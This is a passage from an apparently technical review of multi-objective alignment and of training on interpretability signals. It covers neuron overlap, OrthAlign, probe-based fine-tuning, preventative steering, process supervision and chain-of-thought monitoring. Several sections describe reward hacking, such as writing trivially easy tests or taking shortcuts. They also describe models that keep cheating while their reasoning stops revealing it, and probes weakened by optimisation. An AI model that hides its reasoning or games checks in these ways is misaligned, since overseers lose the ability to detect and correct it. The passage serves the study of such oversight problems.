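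Shared representations could also transfer benefits between objectives. The harmlessness model did much better than the helpfulness model on LLMBar's adversarial tasks, where the wrong response looks helpful, and Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to such responses. But the harmlessness model scored the worse response higher in 84% of AlpacaEval Hard comparisons. It may simply give lower scores to responses that look more helpful, which works only when those responses are worse. The mixed model did not show the same advantage, scoring 21.4% on the task where the harmlessness model scored 74.3%.

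### What do the shared neurons do?

The researchers set the most active tenth of each specialist model's neurons to zero. The harmlessness model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by 12 points, and the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness tasks fell by 7 points. Each model improved slightly on the other objective's tasks, the helpfulness model by about 5 points. The researchers conclude that these neurons support one objective and suppress the other.

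A simpler explanation for much of this pattern could be that the reward model lost part of its signal, which would move accuracy on two-choice tasks towards the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the changes on these tasks were in that direction. The harmlessness model's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the XSTest prompts that a model should answer, and fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on those it should refuse. The scores also became more tightly clustered around zero. Removing random neurons had less effect, so the chosen neurons clearly matter, but the mirrored changes are weak evidence that these neurons suppress the other objective.

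The two specialists' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the shared neurons make up under 5% of the total, but if each set contained a tenth of all neurons, a 50% overlap would mean that nearly 7% were shared.

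In the mixed model, setting the shared neurons to zero lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the neurons found in only one specialist lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference may be due to group size, since a 50% overlap between sets of equal size makes the shared group twice as large as either exclusive group.

The most direct test was activation patching. The researchers ran the mixed model while overwriting the shared neurons' activations with those of one specialist, then repeated this with the other. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.500 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.039, so the patches moved accuracy in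 the same direction almost as often as in opposite directions.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The harmlessness result shows that these neurons carry information on which the specialists disagree. But a neuron that helps decide between answering and refusing should take different values in a model that nearly always answers and one that nearly always refuses. As the earlier single-weight example showed, a model can meet both goals even when they share parts of the network. Shared neurons create a conflict only if the objectives require different neuron values on the same prompt, or if the network cannot learn when to switch between those values.

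### Shared neurons in 7-billion-parameter models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in models that write responses. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on harmlessness preferences and looked for the neurons whose activations changed most. When they copied the activations of 20,000 of these neurons (3% to 6% of the total) into a model without the safety training, this recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance.

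The neurons that changed most in safety training were largely those that changed most in helpfulness training, and they overlapped much less with the neurons for reasoning or information extraction. The researchers copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons between safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models. In Mistral, copying from the helpful model into the safe one raised the helpfulness score by 7.3 and the harm score by 7.4. Copying the other way lowered the harm score by 11.9 and helpfulness by only 1.1. The same neurons affected both objectives, but the amount of helpfulness lost for a given gain in safety was not fixed.

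Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the conflict. The training method could only rescale the activations of existing neurons, which pushes both objectives towards the same neurons. Chen and colleagues say the effect of full fine-tuning is unknown. They also measured helpfulness on BeaverTails with Dai and colleagues' reward model, whose labels could count a fuller answer to a harmful request as more helpful, so part of the trade-off comes from how helpfulness was scored.

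### Can orthogonal updates keep objectives apart?

If interference comes from overlapping weight changes, training the second objective only in directions that the first did not use might prevent it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, do this one objective at a time:

1. Train the model on the first objective, such as harmlessness, which adds a small update $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix being trained.
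2. Split the update by singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the update acts along it.
3. Choose as many weakly used directions as possible. To test a choice, raise their $\sigma_i$ to the average of the strongly used ones and check how far a measure of the model's preference for safe responses falls. By default it must keep at least two-thirds of its value.
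4. Put the chosen directions into a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. When training the next objective, replace each gradient $G$ with $PG$.

For instance, suppose the first objective used the direction $(1,0)$, leaving $(0,1)$ free. The projection reduces a new gradient of $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$. A small step against it lowers the new loss by $16/25$, or 64%, as much as an unrestricted step with the same learning rate. If the new gradient were $(3,0)$, the projection would reduce it to zero and the model could not learn from it. The projection therefore protects the first objective by limiting the second, and helps only if the model can learn the second through the remaining directions.

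Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe responses to openly harmful requests, helpfulness as a win rate against reference answers, and truthfulness as the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The table gives the results with UltraFeedback, one of their two sources of helpfulness and truthfulness data.

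| Model | Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None of the three | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3 | Ordinary DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3 | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Mistral | None of the three | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| Mistral | Ordinary DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |

Most of the harmlessness that ordinary training failed to achieve could be gained with almost no loss elsewhere, so much of the incompatibility here was practical. The evaluation does not show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, because it used openly harmful prompts, on which any refusal scores well.

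The updates still interfered with each other. When Lin and colleagues reversed the order for Llama 3 and trained helpfulness first, harmlessness training then lowered its helpfulness from 77.2% to 61.9%, despite the projection. They still call the method robust to training order because the average of the two scores barely changed. In another test, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as they widened the space for the second objective from 12 directions to 26, which implies that the extra directions were not independent of safety.

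### Why perpendicular changes can still interfere

The projection keeps the second update's outputs perpendicular to the first's within one layer, but later layers can combine them. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, a-b)$, where safety training sets $a = 1$ and helpfulness training changes only $b$. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 reduces the neuron's output from 1 to 0, even though $a$ is unchanged.

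Curvature causes a further problem, because the projection relies on an approximation that holds only near the starting point. Suppose the safety loss is $(x+y^2)^2$ and safety training has reached a minimum at $(0,0)$. The loss there curves upwards only along $x$, so a projection would freeze $x$ and leave $y$ free. Moving along $y$ alone gives a safety loss of $y^4$, which is 0.0001 at $y = 0.1$ but 1 at $y = 1$. The safety loss is zero at $(-1,1)$, but reaching that point requires changing $x$, which the projection prevents.

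Lin and colleagues try to cover larger steps by proving a bound that includes curvature. As written, their theorem limits how much the safety score can rise, but a safety guarantee has to limit how much it can fall. The proof also defines the protected directions by the curvature of the safety score, while the algorithm takes them from the first update, and the two can differ. In Llama-2-7B, *AsFT* (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights mainly at right angles to the direction in which safety training had moved them.

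Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse how ordinary fine-tuning can drift into safety-sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. Let the safety loss be $x^2$ and the fine-tuning loss be $-y - xy$. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient is $(0,-1)$, which has no $x$ component. But as training increases $y$, the gradient gains an $x$ component, so $x$ starts to change too. After a short time $t$, $y$ is about $t$ and $x$ is about $t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $t^4/4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

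Their theorem gives the same fourth-power growth for early training under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first step nearly avoids them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later steps towards them. The main proof also assumes a starting model that is already optimal for safety. The resulting damage, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only where these conditions hold. The proof covers plain gradient descent too. In this example, a projection that froze $x$ at every step would prevent the drift completely, but it would fail if the sensitive directions changed, as in the previous example.

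The evidence for this in language models is still limited. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made safety more sharply curved again in a model's late layers, and that it weakened refusals much more than it reduced accuracy on science questions. In models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, Springer and colleagues found that the overlap between the weight change and the sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning. The overlap did not clearly predict harm under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the compact type of update that OrthAlign uses.

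One response is to update the protected directions during training. Sun and colleagues do this for the opposite purpose, to protect general ability from safety training. They repeatedly estimate a small set of directions that matter for general ability and remove the components of each safety gradient that lie along them. This should handle changing directions better than a fixed projection, but it still relies on a first-order approximation, so its justification holds only for small steps between estimates.

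### Separate experts or a common representation?

Another approach gives each objective its own part of the network. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) proposes AlignX, a system for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It attributes interference to objectives that form separate feature spaces and then conflict when the model answers, a failure it calls axis collapse. This is nearly the opposite of Tanwar and Atanasova's diagnosis. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem's illustration of the problem shows the three objectives' features entangled in the honesty model, so it does not settle which diagnosis is right.

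AlignX first fine-tunes a copy of the model for each objective and records how its weights and average activations change. It then adds three expert modules. For each query, a router estimates which objectives matter. Two scores based on how the activations cluster then adjust how much each expert contributes. The researchers tested AlignX on four models of about 7 billion parameters. The table compares the full AlignX system on Llama 2 with two earlier expert-based systems.

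| System | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe responses (lower is better) | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3Fusion | 80.0% | 28.8% | 41.7% |
| TrinityX | 96.8% | 30.0% | 98.7% |
| AlignX | 91.2% | 29.4% | 91.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 171.5% in win rate comes from the fine-tuning stage alone, which scored 37.45% against 13.79% for H3Fusion. Among the complete systems, AlignX scores far better than H3Fusion on honesty but slightly worse on safety, and it scores below the same researchers' earlier TrinityX on both helpfulness and honesty. Removing the expert modules from AlignX is a better test of separation. This raised unsafe responses from 23.6% to 30.7% and lowered the win rate from 91.9% to 85.6%, though the modules also add parameters, which could explain some of their benefit.

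The same researchers also tried bringing the objectives closer together in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025). Their model computes one hidden state and makes three copies. Each copy is adjusted slightly for one objective, and training penalises the copies for moving far apart. The model then combines their predictions for the next token. On Llama 2, the average score across the three objectives was 56.5%, compared with 55.1% for the alternative, and the copies' representations overlapped more than when the adjustments were independent.

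That small gain is hard to explain if overlap is the main cause of interference. OrthAlign improved results by keeping updates apart, while this method improved them slightly by holding representations together. The amount of overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to whether two objectives will interfere.

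## Can a model be trained on interpretability signals that are also used to check it?

Methods such as OrthAlign use measurements of a network's internals to control what training changes. Developers would also like to use internal measurements to check whether a finished model is safe. Many AI safety researchers doubt that one measurement can do both jobs, because they think a measurement stops being a useful check once a model has been trained on it.

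### The argument for a ban

This worry is the basis of the "most forbidden technique", thezvi's name from March 2025 for training on the methods that developers use to see how a model reached its output. If T is such a method, the argument against training on it depends on four premises:

1. Outputs alone do not always reveal that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, so developers need T.
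2. Training on T rewards a model for passing T, whether the fault has gone or T merely fails to detect it.
3. With enough training, T stops detecting faults that are still there.
4. Developers have no equally good check to put in T's place.

If all four premises hold, developers who train on T may end up with a misaligned model and no good way of finding out. The third premise is empirical, and thezvi's evidence for it came from OpenAI's experiments on written reasoning. thezvi also quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." But Yudkowsky also allowed that such training partly makes a model better aligned and partly makes it harder to read.

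thezvi extends the warning to indirect pressure. If developers use a monitor's findings to repair a training environment, the next model faces some pressure to have only the faults that the monitor misses. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of a check, since developers who find a fault will want to fix it.

The argument is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* puts the law in terms of probability. Even if most models that pass a test are aligned, when developers then optimise for passing, the share of aligned models they get may be no higher than it would have been without the test.

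### How much does a pass prove?

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model is misaligned after it passes a check:

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that a probe passes 10% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 10 misaligned ones and 855 aligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. The table shows how training on the probe could change this.

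| Case | Misaligned before the check | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the probe | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Training only weakens the probe | 10% | 80% | 8.6% |
| Training weakens the probe but also improves the model | 2% | 80% | 1.7% |

In the last case, training makes the model much safer but leaves the probe almost useless as evidence, since a pass lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.7%. Whether training on the probe is worthwhile depends on what developers do with a model that fails. If they would deploy it anyway, training on the probe reduces their risk from 10% to 2%. If they would discard it and try again, keeping the probe out of training is better, because the risk is then 1.2% instead of 1.7%.

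*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on validation, points out that training changes both factors on the right of the equation. In this example, misaligned models become eight times as likely to pass. For a model that passes to be as likely to be aligned as before, the odds of misalignment before the check must fall eightfold, from 1:9 to 1:72, or about 1.4% of models.

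If a model is trained on a badly chosen check, passing that check can even become evidence of misalignment. The reply gives the hypothetical example of training a model to confess few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults might learn this less easily than a misaligned model that never admits anything.

### What if developers save the check for the end?

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that rejecting finished models that fail a misalignment test is different in kind from training models to pass it. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Developers who try ideas at random until a model passes have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If they instead penalise failing the test during training, and a tiny change would make a misaligned model pass,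 their chance is probably about 10%.

The post compares this to trying to find a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking strangers without warning to translate a sentence is a fairly good test. But if a poster announces the sentence and the prize beforehand, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

Keeping the test out of training can be expensive, however. Only 18% of models pass in this example, so developers need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses the example of runs that cost $10 billion each. A developer who can afford only one run cannot reject a failed model and train another, and may do better to use the test in training if that makes alignment more likely.

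The 50% figure also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Ideas from the same research community, tried on similar models, are likely to fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will then get an aligned model only 10% of the time, although a long series of failures should warn them.

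Retrying until a model passes also doesn't make up for a poor test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

### Does the order of training matter?

The forum post that criticised AI labs for running RLHF before capability training accepts the danger but argues for a conditional ban. It compares training to evolution. If developers alternate between penalising the faults that T detects and training for capability, the faults that T misses survive every round, and later training builds on them. If developers train on T once and do no capability training afterwards, those faults cannot multiply. In the post's example, a robot removes the angriest half of humanity, judging by activity in one brain region. Doing this once would leave people calmer, but repeating it over many generations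 would leave them just as angry, with anger that is harder to detect from brain activity.

The comparison fits rejecting finished models better than it fits training. The robot only removes people, whereas training on T changes the model over many small steps, and even one round could alter faults instead of removing them. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends nearly the opposite timing, with the check applied early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. Neither post reports an experiment, so the best timing is still an open question.

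Another argument for a conditional ban is that RLHF and constitutional AI already train on a form of interpretability, because reading a model's words is a way of finding out what it is doing. This is partly right, since a polite answer is weaker evidence of good intentions after RLHF than before. But thezvi permits training on outputs because other checks remain. A comment under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals, while those who train on the internals may have nothing left to check.

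### Can developers keep some probes in reserve?

The obvious remedy is to train on some interpretability signals and keep others for checking. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They fitted several linear probes for toxicity, each on a different set of 500 responses, and trained the model in two ways.

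In the preference runs, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it to favour the response that a probe rated least toxic over the one the probe rated most toxic. A comparison run used a text classifier instead of the probe to select the two responses. In the imitation runs, the model learned from toxic comments while an extra loss term penalised high probe readings.

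The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it rates a random toxic response above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Probes refitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
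| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes still worked well after preference training, and Wehner and Fritz suggest that such training encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read. A simpler explanation is that the probes rated only text written by the original model, so the trained model's own activations never entered the loss. That would not explain why the text classifier did more damage, since it also rated only text, but each result comes from a single run.

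The imitation runs did penalise the model's own activations, and the probe used in the loss became slightly less accurate. However, they were a mild test, because the penalty only reduced toxicity from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses on the 100 prompts Wehner and Fritz used.

A high AUC also does not guarantee that a check still works at its old threshold. Suppose two toxic responses score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If training halves every score, the ranking is still perfect, but both toxic responses now fall below the threshold and pass. Wehner and Fritz think that something like this happened, and that resetting the threshold restores most of the accuracy.

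Resetting a threshold or refitting a probe requires labelled examples from the trained model. Toxicity labels are easy to get because a classifier can score the text. But developers may have no labels they can trust for deception, which is where they most need the probe.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an interpretability researcher writes that after a model is trained against a frozen probe, a new probe will probably still work. The researcher warns that refitting the probe every hundred steps and continuing to train against it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any such probe.

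Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes reserving whole families of interpretability techniques for checking models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, develops ways to train on internals and so has a commercial interest in the question, but it concedes that training on interpretability signals is in tension with using them as checks. It would use tools that need little compute during training, where they must run constantly, and keep slow, thorough ones, which might include AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for a single examination before release. Goodfire acknowledges that the proposal is untested, and that tools which rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information may fail together.

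A reserve check can be useful without being fully independent. In the Bayes example, training on one probe cut misalignment to 2%. If a second, held-out probe still passes only 10% of misaligned models, a model that passes it has a 0.2% chance of being misaligned. If training weakened the second probe until it passed 54% of misaligned models, that chance would rise to the original 1.2%. But if training did not reduce misalignment at all, any weakening of the second probe would leave developers worse off.

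*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains a model using a linear probe that detects whether the model relied on a hint, then uses a second metric to check that the improvement is not an artefact of the probe. The probe's labels came from comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the hint. A second metric based on the same comparison would share some of the probe's errors.

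Developers also lose less by giving up a weak check. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says its author does not yet trust any lie detector for language models. If a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned, passing a probe that passed 60% of misaligned models would lower that chance only to 6.6%. Developers would do better to train on the probe if that halved the risk to 5%, even if a pass then gave no evidence of alignment.

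### Reading a frozen copy of the model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false statements of fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. A second pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

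During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. In the earlier notation, the reward contains $m(h_{\mathrm{ref}})$ instead of $m(h_\phi)$. The policy can raise the score only by writing different text, so the objective does not directly reward it for changing its own activations. This makes the probe a kind of reward model, and the policy could over-optimise it like any other.

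The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the text, which made the model's later claims more accurate. Running the monitor on the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%, so much of the benefit came from using probes to monitor the model rather than to train it. The trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per response, against 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less.

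The scoring probes also remained useful. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's. This is encouraging evidence against the third premise of the ban, but it covers one behaviour, one random seed and 360 training steps, and the researchers accept that further optimisation might change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so its errors could affect both, although the researchers audited samples by hand.

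A frozen copy is a simple way to stop training from changing what a probe reads. *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* argues for this separation more generally. Its author thinks the ban is right for ordinary language models, but not for a system whose reward changes its desires without directly changing the beliefs that the probe reads. The author thinks the human brain works this way. According to a later correction to the post, reward could still reinforce a bad plan that the probe happened to miss. A frozen copy does not remove that risk either.

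### Supplying a trait instead of penalising it

Interpretability can also shape training without scoring the model at all. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. As Lambert explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in words. It collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

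$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no trait}]$$

Developers can use $v$ to monitor the trait, or subtract it from the activations while the model runs. In preventative steering, they add $v$ to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. A small example shows why this can work. Let the strength of the trait be $w + s$, where $w$ comes from the model's weights and $s$ from steering. Suppose the training data fits best at a strength of 1, so the loss is $(w+s-1)^2$. Without steering, training moves $w$ from 0 to 1. With $s = 1$, the loss is already 0 at $w = 0$, so training leaves $w$ at 0, and the trait disappears when developers remove the steering. The loss does not include a detector reading that training could lower.

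Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each presented in 20 different question-and-answer conversations. Facts that are new to a model resemble invented ones, so training on many of them could make it more likely to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning did increase hallucination. Chen and Arditi then used the smallest tested amount of steering that returned hallucination to its original level.

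| Method | Correct answers about the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, vector subtracted when the model runs | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini judged hallucination from the text, so the hallucination scores did not depend on the vector. But the experiment did not test whether the vector could still detect hallucination in the trained model, which matters if developers want to keep using it as a monitor.

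*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests similar constraints on training in models that become broadly misaligned when trained on a narrow bad behaviour. Projecting certain activations during training prevented the broad misalignment, but the models also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Barring weight changes from a small set of directions reduced a measure of broad misalignment by 0.541. Using random directions instead reduced it by 0.149, so part of the benefit came from restricting training at all.

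Goodfire's more ambitious aim is to choose what a model learns from each example. Given a mathematics lesson written like a pirate's speech, the model would learn the mathematics but not the accent. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, though its author is unsure whether choosing among parts of a gradient has the same effect as penalising a reading from an interpretability tool.

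Steering can also affect safety behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded, first without steering and then at the strongest steering setting.

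| Model | Hallucination data and vector | Sycophancy data and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above on the researchers' scale. Most of this side effect was welcome, and it may have undone earlier damage, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. The sycophancy results were less reassuring. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, although the HarmBench figure did not change. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

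## Does supervising a model's reasoning conflict with monitoring it?

The doubts about training on probes also apply to training on written reasoning. Overseers read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing, and process supervision trains on that same text. Early supporters of process supervision nevertheless considered it a safety method, and they had good evidence that it improved reasoning on the tasks they studied.

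### The case for grading steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training methods on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. Training the model to imitate complete human solutions, a simple form of process supervision, left 22.3% of final answers wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left almost the same share wrong, 23.5%. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% contained a mistake after imitation and 19.8% after reinforcement learning.

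Reward models reduced both kinds of error. The best results were 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning, down from previous records of 16.8% and 14.0%. These gains did not require human step labels. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with people's step labels than with its own training labels, perhaps because recognising a valid step in simple arithmetic is easier than working out the answer.

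In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a generator based on GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, they sampled up to 1,860 solutions and used a reward model to select one. They also tested 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with fewer samples for each.

| How the system chose its answer | MATH, % correct | Recent exams, % correct |
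|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Most common answer | 69.6 | 61.3 |

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison is not quite fair. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer and also performs better. They measured performance but only argued for safety, on the grounds that process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, so the reasoning should be easier to follow and less likely to reach a good result by bad means. They did not test whether an overseer could catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, and they did not train their generator on the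 scores. They also said that the result might not hold outside mathematics.

The tax can differ when developers use step scores to train the policy. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It found that correct steps were hard to define and check in general reasoning, and that the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

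### Approving an action without rewarding its results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied a related idea to whole actions in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how promising it looks:

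$$\text{Ordinary: } \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The overseer may consider consequences as far ahead as they like when judging an action, but training optimises only the approval of that action, not anything received at later steps.

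In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Suppose that a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time, and that the overseer's approval is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones. Ordinary training, without discounting, credits the test-writing step with the expected later reward, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. MONA credits that step with the overseer's approval instead, so it favours thorough tests.

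MONA gives no credit to a good plan that the overseer does not recognise, even if the plan works, and it does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. But it shows that a process can be supervised without grading the chain of thought. An overseer can approve a finished set of tests without scoring the reasoning that led to them, so the reasoning remains available as a held-out check.

### Why ungraded reasoning is useful to an overseer

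OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning tends to be informative. Training does not penalise the content of the reasoning, so the model has no incentive to leave anything out. Training also favours reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers, so the text tends to contain the thinking that matters to the answer.

Experiments have found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for reward hacking during the training of a stronger reasoning model. It caught 95% of certain hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also found that access to the reasoning helps, and that longer reasoning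 is usually easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods but warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

How grading affects this check depends on what the grader rewards. Suppose a model can attempt a coding task properly, which passes the tests 60% of the time, or take a shortcut that always passes. The table shows its expected reward for three kinds of behaviour, first from the test result alone and then with a penalty or bonus of 0.5 for the reasoning.

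| Behaviour | Test result only | Penalty for stating a shortcut | Bonus for correct steps | Bonus for informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper solution, described in the reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Shortcut, described in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut, with reasoning that describes a proper solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The penalty discourages shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning, but a shortcut it leaves out still earns the full reward. A bonus for correct steps has the same weakness whenever the output does not have to follow from the steps. In school arithmetic it usually does follow, which helps to explain why process supervision worked so well there. A bonus for informative reasoning keeps the shortcut visible but does not discourage it, so somebody still has to read the reasoning and act on it.

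These incentives matter only if the model can behave in the third way. If it has to write a shortcut down to carry it out, the penalty and the bonus for correct steps both favour the proper solution. That may partly explain why reinforcement learning made reasoning less monitorable in some of the experiments that *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes and left it legible in others. The post proposes checking before training whether the rewards for the output and the reasoning conflict, and predicts a loss of monitorability when they do.

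### Google's accidental experiment

In an earlier experiment, Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The penalty helped a little at first, but with more training the model went on cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case that Google produced by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning.

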